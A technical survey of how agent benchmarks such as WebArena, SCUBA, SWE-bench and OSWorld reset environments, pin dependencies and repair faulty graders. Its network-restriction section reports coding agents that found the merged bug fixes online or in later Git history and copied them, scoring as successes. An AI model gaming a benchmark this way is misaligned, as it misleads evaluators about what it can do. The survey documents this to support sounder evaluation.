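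WEBSERV replaces Docker with Incus, another container system, and runs it on a file system with block-level copy-on-write. The file system divides each file into small blocks. A new container starts with references to the original's blocks instead of copies. When the database changes a block, the file system writes the new version elsewhere and redirects only that container's reference. The containers still share the other blocks, so placing an order uses only a few new ones. To reset the site, the experimenters replace the container as before, which discards only the blocks that no other container uses.

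For the shop, Lu and colleagues measured the following:

| Per copy | WEBSERV | Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | 1.8 s | 9.0 s |
| Storage | 28 MiB | 6.8 GiB |
| Memory | 1.74 GiB | 1.63 GiB |

At these rates, 200 copies need about 5.5 GiB of storage under WEBSERV and 1.3 TiB under Docker. Memory use is nearly the same under both, and 200 WEBSERV copies would take nearly 350 GiB. Lu and colleagues ran more than 200 copies at once on a machine with 1,024 GiB of memory. They compared WEBSERV with what they call a naïve Docker setup. Docker can also run on a file system that copies blocks, so the storage saving probably comes more from the file system than from Incus.

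The WEBSERV paper in places describes its launches as taking less than a second and Docker's as taking about a minute, but the measured difference is only seven seconds. Saving seven seconds on each of Andrade and colleagues' 910 resets would cut less than two hours from the 22 they took. The two setups used different hardware and sites, and a container may launch well before the website inside it is ready to use.

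Low storage use let Lu and colleagues produce many episodes. They ran up to 512 episodes in parallel across four servers and collected 200 in each training step of about 12 minutes, or roughly 1,000 an hour. An episode averaged 11 turns and 77,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). The websites ran on those servers, while the model being trained needed 64 graphics processors.

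Separate containers give every agent the same starting state, but the same click can still have different results. If search results load a moment after the click, an agent that looks at the page too early won't see them. WEBSERV therefore tracks the page's network requests and waits until none has been outstanding for a set period, such as half a second. If that doesn't happen within a time limit, WEBSERV returns an error. Waiting this way prevents many incomplete views, but it can't detect a job that the server has queued for later.

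In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), Wang, Ding and colleagues used WEBSERV to give each WebArena task its own container, because one task's writes could contaminate another. They also set the models' temperature to 0, which turns off deliberate random sampling. They still could not reproduce runs exactly, which they attribute to the environment and to small variations in the systems serving the model, so they ran every evaluation three times.

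Their results allow a rough estimate of the remaining variation. Without assistance, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent attempted 165 tasks three times each. It succeeded in 72.7% of attempts, or about 360, and solved 80.0% of the tasks, or 132, at least once. The agent made 396 attempts at those 132 tasks, so about 36 of these attempts failed. Each task with both successes and failures had one or two failed attempts, so between about 18 and 36 tasks had mixed outcomes.

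Those tasks supply matched pairs for testing judges. Web episodes remained expensive even with the faster containers. Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to several competing methods in a text-based science game, but only to their own method on WebArena, because the websites were slower and cost much more to use.

### When experimenters cannot copy the server

Neither kind of copying is possible if a company hosts the software on its own servers. The 300 tasks in *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) have this problem because they run on Salesforce, a commercial platform for managing sales and customer service. Agents work in a developer "org", a separate environment that Salesforce provides for testing. Returning an org to its initial state would mean creating a new one, which Dai and colleagues considered impractical for large-scale evaluation.

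Instead, they download a set of the org's configuration files before the run, compare them with the files afterwards, and revert the ones that the agent changed. They do this separately for each task, based on which settings they expect an agent to change. The reset undoes everything if the agent makes only the expected changes. Any change that the reset can't detect and undo remains.

One SCUBA task asks the agent to add a field called "Days to close" to sales opportunity records and make it visible only to marketing users. The reset can delete the field and restore the permissions. But suppose the agent adds the field to customer accounts by mistake before adding it to opportunities. A reset that compares only the settings for opportunities will leave the extra field in the org, where the next agent will find it. This kind of reset is therefore least reliable after an agent makes an unexpected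 mistake, and experimenters who test judges particularly need episodes with such mistakes.

Comparing every configuration file would catch the extra field but miss changes to the org's customer records, activity logs and scheduled jobs. If an agent deletes a customer record and the reset recreates it, the copy may have a different identifier, which would break links from other records. No reset can recall an email the agent has sent. Leftover settings can also make a task easier. In another SCUBA task, the agent has to switch on the sales territory feature if it is off, then set up a territory model. If the reset removes the model but leaves the feature on, the next agent has fewer steps.

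SCUBA can run many browsers or desktops in parallel, and with self-hosted models the whole benchmark takes less than 90 minutes. Separate browsers keep cookies apart, but agents that log in to the same org still share its settings. Experimenters could check a reset by downloading the configuration again and comparing it with the original, then replacing the org if differences remain. That check would miss leftover records and messages. Salesforce can also update its software between runs, so hosted services, like live websites, can change between runs.

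### Recorded network traffic

Once experimenters have recorded a website's traffic, they no longer need the website for some purposes. A browser sends the server an HTTP request containing an address and sometimes the contents of a form, and the server returns a response with a status code and usually some content. An HTTP trace stores these requests and responses in order. WebArena Verified, a revised version of WebArena, uses these traces to score runs offline.

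Offline scoring is valuable because people often discover mistakes in scoring programs only after the runs have finished. Andrade and colleagues compared the verdicts of VisualWebArena's original programs with human verdicts and found that the programs passed only 58% of the successful runs. About 15% of the runs they passed were failures. After repairs, the programs passed 92% of the successful runs and none of the failures in the same sample.

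One faulty program scored tasks that asked the agent to subscribe to every forum matching a description. When no forum matched, the program checked only that the agent had added no subscriptions, so an agent that did nothing passed. The repaired version also checks whether the agent visited pages where it could have found matching forums. A trace contains the addresses of the pages the agent requested, so experimenters could apply the new check to old runs without restarting the forum.

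A trace is enough to score a task that ends on a particular page, such as WebArena's request to show the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user. It also contains any forms the agent submitted and the server's replies. If the task is a question, scoring it also requires the agent's final answer, which experimenters have to save separately. Like a log of tool calls, a trace can show what a state diff misses, such as lookups and changes the agent later reversed.

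But a trace contains only what passed between the browser and the server, so it may not show what happened to an order after the shop accepted it. It also usually omits text that the agent typed into a form but never submitted. If a new scoring rule depends on a database value that never appeared in a response, experimenters need a saved copy of the database as well.

Replaying a trace to a new agent is harder than rescoring an old run. A live server calculates each response from the request and its current state:

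response = f(request, state).

A replay program has only the responses from one recorded path. If the recorded agent searched for "opaque phone case" and the new one searches for "phone case opaque", the program has no response for the new search. It could return the old results, but a real search engine might have ranked the products differently.

The same request can also require different responses at different times. The shopping cart's address may stay the same while its contents change. If the recorded agent opened the cart before and after adding a phone case, the program has two responses to choose from, and returning them in their original order works only if the new agent does everything in the same order. One-time codes in forms cause another difficulty, because a new request may contain a different code even when the agent does the same thing.

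Recording more runs doesn't solve the problem, because 10 possible actions at each of 11 steps make 100 billion possible sequences. Zhou and colleagues raised a similar objection to benchmarks built from saved pages, where agents can visit only the states stored in advance.

Judges only read a finished episode, so any number of them can assess the same recording without the website running. An agent that chooses its own actions needs a live server. To start a new agent partway through an old run, experimenters can launch a fresh container, resend the recorded requests up to that point and then let the agent take over. While resending the requests, they have to replace expired login sessions and one-time codes, and compare the new responses with the recorded ones to confirm that the site has reached the same state.

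## SWE-bench: code repositories in pinned images

Most projects store their code in Git, which saves each change as a commit, so anyone can restore the files as they were years ago. SWE-bench, a benchmark public since late 2023, uses this history to turn 2,294 resolved issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects into tasks. But Git restores only the project's own files, and the code relied on many other packages. Most of those have changed since, so experimenters also have to recover the right versions.

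### From an old bug to a repeatable task

Suppose users of a date library report that it accepts 30 February. A developer fixes the bug in a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes, and the maintainers merge it into the project. The pull request also adds a test that checks that 30 February produces an error. To make a task, experimenters split the pull request into a solution patch, which changes the library's code, and a test patch. They set the repository to the commit just before the merge, install the packages it needs, and give the agent the code and the bug report but neither patch.

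They also have to check that the tests detect the bug. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 21,000 such tasks, sets three conditions. At least one test from the test patch must fail before the solution patch is applied, every test that failed must pass afterwards, and every test that passed must still pass. The tests that go from failing to passing check the required change. The others check the frame condition, which is that nothing else should change, but they cover only part of it, so an agent that fixes the date check but breaks an untested function will still pass.

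SWE-bench's harness is the software that runs and scores the tasks. When the agent finishes, the harness applies the agent's changes as a patch in a fresh container and runs the tests there, so programs the agent left running can't affect the score. The next episode also starts from a new container.

SWE-bench grades are only as reliable as the tests that produce them. For the 500-task subset SWE-bench Verified, three developers reviewed each task for a clear description and fair tests. Even so, *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by the research organisation Epoch AI to its own runs of the subset, reports an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks are faulty and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

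### The layers and their size

SWE-bench originally ran without containers, using conda, a tool that installs a chosen version of Python and its packages in a separate folder. According to SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024), this left too much unspecified, and results varied with the user's platform and settings. After the team moved to Docker, the reference fix (the original developer's patch) passed in 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks.

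The harness builds each task's image in three stages. The base image contains the Ubuntu operating system and conda. One of about 60 environment images then adds a version of Python and the packages that a group of tasks shares. Finally, the instance image adds the project's code at the right commit and any packages that only this task needs. Epoch AI, which released a public set of the images in 2025, found that the 850 tasks from Django, a web framework, share 12 environment images.

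SWE-bench gives the total size of its images as about 2,000 GB. Users who keep only the base and environment images need about 100 GB, but must rebuild the instance images for each run. Epoch AI got 3,129 GiB by adding up the individual image sizes, but 684 GiB when it counted each shared layer once.

The 684 GiB still contained a lot of duplication. In the Django task that Epoch AI examined, the instance layer took 330 MB, of which 291 MB was Git history. Epoch AI copied the repository into the environment image instead, so that many tasks could share it. The instance stage then only had to set the files to the right commit, which reduced its layer to 40 MB. For matplotlib, a plotting library, moving a large set of typesetting and graphics programs to the environment image reduced one top layer from 1,900 MB to 110 MB. These and other changes reduced the full set from 684 to 67 GiB and Verified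 from 189 to 30 GiB.

Old software complicated even simple changes. Epoch AI wanted to stop pip, Python's package installer, from leaving downloaded files in the images. Setting the relevant option to 1, as is normal with modern pip, crashed the pip versions in the oldest tasks. Setting it to 0 worked everywhere, although that looks as if it should tell pip to keep the files.

Sharing the repository is also risky, because a copy of the latest version includes the commits that fixed the bugs. Epoch AI warned that an agent might find them, and it now removes the later history whenever it starts a container. *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025), by the coding-agent company LogicStar, describes a way to save space without storing those commits. LogicStar arranged each project's tasks by date and stored each one as the difference from the task before. Docker allows at most 125 layers per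 image, so Django's tasks had to be split into two chains.

Git combines thousands of items into a single large file, and Docker stores the whole file again whenever it changes. LogicStar split it into a small file for each task. It measured a drop in the size of the Verified images from 240 GiB to 31 GiB, or 5 GiB as a single compressed archive. Docker's public registry also limited users without an account to 100 images every six hours, so downloading 500 could take up to 30 hours.

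Episodes run quickly once the images are on the machine. Epoch AI ran all 500 Verified tasks in 62 to 73 minutes on one computer with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. Each full run used 100 to 150 million tokens, or 200,000 to 300,000 per episode, most of them repeated text that the model provider had already cached.

### One image for many tasks

Experimenters can save much more by designing tasks to share an image. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed SWE-bench's procedure in *SWE-smith*. They first built a working image for one recent commit of each project, then planted bugs in that code. A language model wrote some of the bugs, and a program made others by changing operators or removing conditions. They kept a bug if it made at least one passing test fail. The original code is the known solution, and hundreds of tasks can use the same image.

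The sizes in the table are the published figures, converted to decimal units and divided by the number of tasks. The figure for SWE-Mirror, which also moves tasks into shared images, comes from *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026).

| Collection | Tasks | Images in total | Storage per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 6 TB | 2.5 GB |
| SWE-bench, original images | 2,290 | 734 GB | 320 MB |
| SWE-bench, Epoch AI's images | 2,290 | 72 GB | 31 MB |
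| SWE-smith | 50,137 | 291 GB | 5.8 MB |
| SWE-Mirror | about 60,000 | about 100 GB | 1.7 MB |

The SWE-Gym total is probably too high, because it roughly equals the number of images times their average size of 2.6 GB, which counts shared layers more than once.

Sharing one environment among many tasks also saves labour. Yang and colleagues estimate that collecting SWE-bench's 11 tasks from Flask, another web framework, took 38 hours of human work, mostly spent working out how to install each old version. They set up one recent version in 10 minutes and got 267 tasks from it. Their whole collection took one person about 20 hours and cost $1,360.

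The planted bugs are less useful for ground-truth episodes than these figures suggest. The failing tests are already in the repository, where the agent can read them, and Yang and colleagues say the tasks are not suitable for evaluation without changes such as deleting those tests. A judge may also find it easier to recognise a bug that a program made by reversing a condition than a developer's mistake.

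Yang and colleagues also tried recreating old bugs in recent code by having a language model rewrite the current files to undo past fixes. This recovered 92 of 100 Django tasks sampled from SWE-bench, and in 84 of them, exactly the same tests failed as in the original. The method avoids installing old packages, but the bug report may no longer quite fit the surrounding code.

Other collections keep each task's original commit but share one installation among several tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues grouped SWE-rebench's tasks by project version, so that fixes to versions 1.2.1 and 1.2.3 use the same packages, taken from the latest commit in the group. A language model read each project's documentation and proposed installation commands, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes building environments for at most ten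 pull requests per repository and running the rest in the environment closest in time. Some package is more likely to have the wrong version when the pull request and the environment are further apart in time.

### How packages drift

Wrong versions can also appear when nobody changes the task. The installation script for one Django task requires version 3.3.2 or newer of asgiref, a helper package. The script doesn't pin the package to one version, so the installer normally takes the newest release that meets the condition.

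Suppose the date library has a similar line that requires version 3 or newer of a text parser. In March, one laboratory builds the image, the installer chooses parser 3.4, and the reference fix passes. In June, the parser's developers release version 4.0, which renames a function. In July, a second laboratory builds the image from the same instructions and gets 4.0. The date library still calls the function by its old name, so the test crashes and the reference fix fails.

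An agent that writes the right fix will now fail too. Conversely, if parser 4.0 itself rejects 30 February, the test passes without any change to the library, and an agent that does nothing succeeds.

Later software can also give an agent information it should not have. Jain's 2026 post for the coding company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing structured data. The image, built after the fix, had the corrected version of jq installed. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug with that version, concluded that the developers had already fixed it, and started looking for their fix.

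Rebuilding a Docker image rarely produces an identical one. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile, the list of instructions from which Docker builds an image. Only 1,123 (56%) produced an image. The failures included broken builds, timeouts and repositories that were no longer accessible. Solarin then built each working Dockerfile twice and compared the hashes of the two images, which matched for only 30 pairs (2.7%). Setting all timestamps to a fixed value made another 209 pairs (18.6%) match, but 884 (78.7%) still differed.

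Most of these differences are not drift that would affect the tests. The two builds ran on the same platform, probably too close together for many packages to have changed, and the remaining differences were often in system logs (43% of the pairs Solarin inspected) or caches (37%). A different time in an installation log, for example, won't make a test fail. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes bitwise reproducibility, where every bit matches, from functional reproducibility, where the image contains the same software at the same versions. Its weakest standard, rebuildability, requires only that the build still runs.

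An answer key needs something close to the functional standard and proof that the reference fix still passes. In the parser example, the July image is rebuildable, but its answer key is wrong. Conversely, an image could differ from the original in thousands of timestamps and still give every agent the correct score.

### Remedies for drift

The available remedies fix different parts of the environment:

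| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file, a list of exact package versions | The installer can't choose a newer release | System libraries, and packages that their owners have withdrawn |
| Dated package index, which hides releases after a chosen day | Package choice for old projects that have no lock file | System libraries, withdrawn packages, and any difference from what the developers really used |
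| Snapshot archive, a dated copy of an operating system's packages | System libraries and compilers | Packages from Python's own index |
| Nix-style build, which identifies every input by a hash | Packages, libraries and compilers together | The work of describing each old project, and sources that have gone offline |
| Stored image | Every file as it was when the image worked | The host's kernel, the clock and outside servers |

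A lock file is easy to make if the environment works today. Badertdinov and colleagues save the exact versions after each successful installation to recreate the environment later. Few old projects come with such a file, but a dated index can help. If the date library's bug dates from May 2021, the index limits the installer to packages from before then, so it chooses the versions it would have chosen at the time. But the developers may have been using older versions than the newest available, and a package may have been broken that week.

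Neither method covers programs outside Python, such as the typesetting software that matplotlib needs, but experimenters can get those from a snapshot archive. Nix, a package manager, handles Python packages and other programs in one build. Experimenters specify the source code, compiler and libraries for every package, and Nix builds each one in isolation and blocks unexpected downloads. This gives the most control over a rebuild, but it would take a great deal of work for thousands of old repositories with unusual installation steps.

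A stored image avoids rebuilding, so it is probably the best basis for repeated episodes. Malka and colleagues point out that someone has to keep these large files available, that they usually work on only one type of processor, and that they are difficult to change or audit. Epoch AI's collection, for example, has 2,290 tested images for x86 processors but only 1,819 for ARM processors, which Epoch AI had not tested. The original instructions had failed to produce four of the 2,294 x86 images.

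Even a stored image is pinned only if experimenters request it by its hash. The usual name ends in a tag such as "latest", which the owner can assign to a different image at any time. It is also sensible to keep a lock file with the image, because someone will eventually need to repair the image, which usually means rebuilding it.

### Tests that expire or need another server

A stored image does not fix the date, so tests that depend on the date can start to fail. Suppose a test for a web library creates a cookie that expires on 1 January 2026 and checks that the library sends it. The test passes until that date, after which the library correctly discards the cookie and the test fails for every agent. Security certificates saved among a project's test files can cause the same problem when they expire.

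Containers share the host's clock, so the date inside one is hard to set. Experimenters can intercept the program's requests for the time and return an earlier date, or run the task in a virtual machine with its own clock. For Python code, they can use freezegun, a library that replaces the clock within a test. As with the simulated applications, a completely frozen clock breaks timeouts. Correcting the expired date in the test is often easier, but the task then differs from the one other laboratories ran.

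Outside servers cause less regular failures. One of SWE-bench's 12 projects is requests, a library for sending web requests. Many of its older tests contact httpbin, a public service that returns a description of whatever it receives. If the service is slow or offline, a correct patch fails, though it may pass an hour later. Running a copy of httpbin inside the sandbox and directing the tests to it solves this. Some versions of matplotlib also rely on an outside server during installation, when they download the source code of Qhull, a geometry library. Experimenters have to save that code in advance if an agent may need to recompile the project offline.

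Such problems have led developers to leave tasks out of published scores. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. OpenAI also used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic later fixed its setup and ran all 500. Epoch AI itself excludes 16 tasks, typically because their tests need network access or their listed packages are incompatible with the project. Agents in another team's runs had solved 11 of those 16 at least once, so most could be solved in some environment.

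Leaving out 23 of the 500 tasks makes little difference to most comparisons but adds some uncertainty. A model that solves 334 of the remaining 477 scores 70.0%. Its score on all 500 could range from 66.8%, if it failed every missing task, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. In a test of judges, the omissions also remove episodes in which the environment itself malfunctions.

### Restricting the network

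Blocking the internet prevents outside servers from affecting an episode and keeps agents from looking up the bug fixes, which are public. Jain had a language model examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. According to this auditor, in 57% of the runs the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from later commits in the image's Git history. Overall, the agent retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful runs.

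Jain then ran the benchmark under stricter conditions. The agent received a repository with only a single commit, and the harness restored the history only for scoring. A proxy blocked internet traffic except to approved package registries, so the agent could still install software.

| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Standard conditions | Strict conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
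| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point. Cursor sells a coding assistant that competes with Anthropic's, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study. Cursor's images predated the SWE-bench team's removal of later commits, so newer images would allow less copying from the history.

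The drop is smaller than the share of copied fixes would suggest. At 87.1%, Opus 4.8 Max solved about 637 tasks, and a 63% share of copied fixes would be about 400 of those. Under strict conditions it solved only about 100 fewer tasks. The model could apparently have solved most of the copied tasks on its own, or it found the answers some other way, possibly through the package registries. If a Python library's next release included the fix, an agent with registry access could install that release and read the corrected code.

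If the agent copies the fix, its code passes every test and the answer key marks the episode as a success. To measure whether a judge notices the copying, experimenters need a second label, based on a log of the agent's web requests and commands.

Blocking all network access also cuts off the package registries, so the experimenters must provide in advance everything the agent might reasonably install. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) puts all the dependencies for 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages into prebuilt images, so the tests need no downloads. This is enough for scoring, but an agent that tries to install a debugging tool or a newer compiler still can't, and may fail where a developer with an ordinary connection would succeed.

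A mirror, a private copy of a package registry, gives agents more freedom. The earlier SWE-rebench system uses mirrors of Python's package index and the operating system's packages, mainly to speed up installation and rely less on outside servers. To also stop agents from copying fixes, a mirror would have to hide everything released after the task's date, including later versions of the project itself. Whoever runs the mirror also has to store the packages and add any others that agents need.

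Jain's single-commit repositories also prevent agents from reading old commits to learn why a piece of code exists, as developers often do. Epoch AI deletes only the commits after the issue, which removes the fix but keeps the earlier history.

### Rerunning the reference fix

Experimenters can detect most of these faults by running each task's tests on the original code and again with the reference fix applied. They score the fix as if an agent had submitted it. The original code must fail the tests that define the bug, and the fixed code must pass. If the fixed code fails, something in the environment has changed or broken. If the original code passes, a newer package may have removed the bug.

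Live benchmarks, which keep adding recent issues, run this check routinely because every new task has to pass it. Repeating it regularly on old tasks requires no model and little computing. SWE-bench estimates that a 16-core machine with all the images stored can score 300 tasks in under 15 minutes. At that rate, one pass through all 2,294 tasks would take about two hours, and checking both versions of the code would take about four.

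A single pass can miss tests that fail only occasionally. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues ran each task three times and kept it only if every test gave the same result each time. But a test that fails at random in 5% of runs has about an 86% chance of giving three identical results (0.95³ + 0.05³). Repeating the checks over several months catches more of these tests, as well as failures caused by expired dates, which three runs on the same afternoon cannot catch. These checks show only that the environment still accepts one correct solution, not whether it would reject a different correct one, and they leave out variation from the agent itself.

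If a weekly check fails, every score since the last successful check is in doubt. Experimenters who saved the agents' patches can repair the image, confirm that the reference fix passes again, and rescore the patches there. They need to rerun an agent only if the fault could have misled it while it was working, for instance by making the agent's own test of a correct fix fail.

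## OSWorld: desktop virtual machines and two years of repairs

A desktop task may depend not only on files and packages, as a coding task does, but also on which windows are open, where the cursor is and what a web page shows that day. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, has 369 desktop tasks on Ubuntu Linux, in programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. The agent works in a virtual machine with a complete desktop and an internet connection, where it sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard.

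### One episode from snapshot to score

Each OSWorld task, such as making a copy of the last two slides of a presentation, has a configuration file that names a VM snapshot and lists the steps to run before and after the agent's work. According to Xie and colleagues, the harness first reverts the VM to that snapshot, which removes whatever the last episode left on the machine. The set-up steps then download the task's files, open programs or browser tabs and adjust the windows, so that the agent starts with work already in progress. The agent acts until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.

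Post-processing comes next and can save open files, bring a window to the front or restart a program. Finally, a script copies the evidence out of the VM and checks it. The evidence may be a presentation file, Chrome's cookies or an email program's account settings, which the script has to decrypt. The benchmark uses 134 evaluation functions.

If the harness saves the presentation during post-processing, an agent that edited the slides but forgot to save them still passes, and a judge who fails it for not saving will disagree with the answer key. About 8% of tasks are deliberately impossible. An agent passes these by declaring that it can't do them, so the label depends on that declaration and not on the state of the machine.

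### The same disk, a different start

A separate snapshot for every task would take gigabytes, so many tasks share one, and the set-up steps build the rest of the starting state each time. The snapshot fixes the state before these steps, but the agent starts after them, so its starting state, s(0), also depends on how they went.

*Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, gives the example of a task in which the user asks the agent to copy a screenshot from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document. To put the cursor on the ninth line, the set-up script opens the document in LibreOffice Writer and presses the down arrow eight times, 0.01 seconds apart. If Writer is still loading, the presses have no effect and the document opens with the cursor on the first line. An agent that pastes the picture there has done what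 the user asked, but the answer key has the picture on the ninth line.

This kind of fault broke the set-up of several tasks. The old script sent the VM a command to open a file and went straight to the next step, while the repaired version waits for the file-opening step to finish. XLANG Lab also tuned the pauses between steps by trial and error for different types of cloud machine. Waiting for an event is safer than using a fixed pause, because the length of the pause is a guess about the machine's speed. But the script has to wait for the right event, since a window can appear before its document has loaded.

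Machine speed also matters after the start. A typical run pauses for three seconds after each action, and on a slow machine a menu may not have opened by then. XLANG Lab mentions cases where machine performance correlated with evaluation results, which it calls seemingly absurd.

### From VMware files to 50 cloud machines

At first, OSWorld ran on the researcher's own computer. XLANG Lab distributed a disk file and a configuration file for VMware, a commercial program that runs virtual machines, and the software saved the snapshot when a user first ran it. In theory several VMs could run side by side, but they used much of a personal computer's capacity. VMware also became harder to download after Broadcom bought it.

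In the summer of 2024, XLANG Lab put the VM inside a Docker container. The container runs QEMU, an open-source alternative to VMware, and QEMU runs the VM. The agent still gets a complete desktop with its own kernel, and experimenters can start and delete the container like any other. One server could run eight or even 16 environments this way.

XLANG Lab next followed the example of WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows that had cut its evaluation time from over ten hours to 20 minutes by using many cloud machines at once. The lab extended its support for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, to run up to 50 environments in parallel. Ten hours of work split evenly among 50 machines would take 12 minutes, though one long episode can delay the finish. XLANG Lab says that an evaluation now takes minutes, while Xie and colleagues say on their project website that it takes up to an hour.

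The move to the cloud made large programs slower to open the first time. A cloud machine gets its disk from an image that the provider keeps in separate storage. Copying the whole image first would delay the machine's start, so the provider makes the disk available at once and fetches each block when a program first reads it, which is called lazy loading. LibreOffice took a minute to open because its files had to arrive over the network.

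A second launch on the same machine is faster because the blocks are already loaded, but experimenters who use a fresh machine for every episode get the slow first launch each time. Lazy loading can also cause the timing fault in the Writer task. A script that allows ten seconds for a document to open may work on the developer's computer and fail on a new cloud machine, even though the two disks have identical contents.

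XLANG Lab reduced the image from 50 GB to 25 GB and adjusted the disk's read and write capacity, which also lowered the cost. The smaller image doesn't eliminate lazy loading, since the virtual machine still has to fetch LibreOffice's own files, and XLANG Lab doesn't report a launch time for it. Experimenters could also open each program once before the set-up steps begin, which would fetch most of the blocks in advance but make each reset slower.

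### More than 300 problems after 400 hours of checks

Before the release in April 2024, the developers checked the tasks in four rounds that took over 400 hours, or a little more than an hour per task. They spent hundreds more hours on maintenance afterwards. Even so, by the summer of 2025 they had collected more than 300 reports of problems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, ByteDance and others. About ten people worked for roughly two months to check the reports and fix the problems. The repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, came out in July 2025.

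If all ten worked full time, the repair took about 3,200 hours, which is eight times as long as the original checks and around ten hours per report. The true figure is probably lower because many of them were students with other work, but the repair still seems to have taken more labour than the original checks, which were meant to prevent the need for it.

XLANG Lab partly blames the way researchers use benchmarks. Each laboratory runs its own copy and gains nothing by reporting a fault. Some laboratories correct the tasks privately, or change them to get higher scores, so their results are no longer comparable. Developers who want a verified score can now have XLANG Lab run their agents on its own platform.

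Many of the reports were about ambiguous instructions or graders that rejected valid solutions. The table lists the main faults that came from outside the VM.

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed page structure | Apple's product comparison page changed the parameters in its address | Update the code that reads the page, or check the page's address with approximate matching |
| CAPTCHAs, tests meant to keep out automated visitors | The car rental site Budget.com began to use them | Use a proxy, keep one fixed network address for the task, or change to a similar site |
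| Blocked addresses | NBA.com restricts access by region | Send the traffic through a proxy |
| Passed or unavailable dates | A task asks for a reservation that the venue no longer offers | Extend booking periods from four months to eight or more, change the venue, or calculate dates when the task runs |
| File hosting | Google Drive temporarily blocked all downloads of the task files when demand was high | Move the files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets |

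Google Drive held both the files for the starting states and the correct results for scoring, so blocked access could spoil an episode during setup or scoring. Moving the files was a lasting repair. The other remedies have side effects or need further maintenance.

Checking a page's address instead of its structure makes the grader less likely to reject a correct result after a site redesign. But it may make the grader accept some incorrect results, because the address shows only which page the agent requested, not what appeared on the screen. Approximate matching could also accept a search with one wrong filter.

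A proxy passes requests through another computer, so they reach the website from that computer's address. This may get past a block, but the website may also show different prices or a different language. OSWorld's user guide warns that tasks will fail and scores will fall if users haven't configured the proxy and Google accounts. Two laboratories with the same VM image and the same agent can therefore get different scores.

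Some changes can't be repaired without changing the task. The speed test site speedtest.net used to let visitors export their results as a spreadsheet file, but later removed the option. A task that asks for the export is then impossible, and an agent that correctly says so will be marked as failing until someone changes the answer key. XLANG Lab added a field to the task files that marks tasks whose environment may change, so experimenters can leave them out.

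### Accounts and answers outside the snapshot

Eight of the 369 tasks use Google Drive. Reverting the VM doesn't affect files on Google's servers, so the set-up has to log in and prepare them over the network. Google may ask for more verification when a login comes from a new address or an unfamiliar machine, and a cloud machine that starts afresh for each episode can trigger this check. The developers allow users to configure these tasks by hand or leave them out, so a published score may cover either 369 or 361 tasks.

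Live data can also change the correct answer. For tasks about changing facts, such as a researcher's citation count, Xie and colleagues wrote functions that look up the current value at scoring time. This keeps the answer key up to date without manual work. But if the agent correctly reports 1,204 citations and the count rises to 1,205 before the grader looks it up, the agent fails because of something that happened after it answered. If the experimenters don't save the value the grader retrieved, they can't later tell this episode from one in which the agent misread the page.

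### Scores on a changing benchmark

The repairs also changed the benchmark. Epoch AI's review of OSWorld found that the July 2025 release updated most task instructions and evaluation functions, and that about another 10% of the instructions had changed since. XLANG Lab, however, says the team mainly changed the graders and edited instructions only when necessary. On either account, scores from before and after the release are not directly comparable. Epoch AI points out that fixing an impossible or needlessly difficult task can raise an agent's score even if the agent has not improved.

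About 10% of the tasks rely on live internet data. In one that Epoch AI calls particularly brittle, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend on TripAdvisor. The grader looks for elements at exact positions in the page's structure, so if TripAdvisor adds one more layer around them, the grader marks a correct search as failed.

Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. These errors matter more as agents improve. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, so it fails 16.5% of the time. If a tenth of the tasks still rejected correct work, they could account for about 60% of its recorded failures. This is a worst case, because some errors favour the agent and the developers have continued to fix tasks. But experimenters who take a strong agent's failures as ground truth should first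 check a sample by hand.

Automatic checks could find some of these faults earlier. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common interface for agent benchmarks, with tests that each benchmark should pass. The tests check that repeating a reset leaves the same state as resetting once and that parallel tasks don't affect each other. Each benchmark must also include a few tasks with a scripted agent that always solves them. If the script stops getting full marks, something has broken, much as when the reference fix fails in a coding task. The script needs no language model, so the check is easy to repeat, but it covers only those few tasks.

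The CUBE Registry, the project's public catalogue, lists OSWorld as "degraded". According to the *cube registry* README, an entry gets this status if it fails a test on cloud machines and keeps it until someone fixes the problem. But on OSWorld's page, this test is also marked as not yet run, so readers can't tell from the status what is wrong, or whether the fault lies in OSWorld or in the software that connects it to CUBE.

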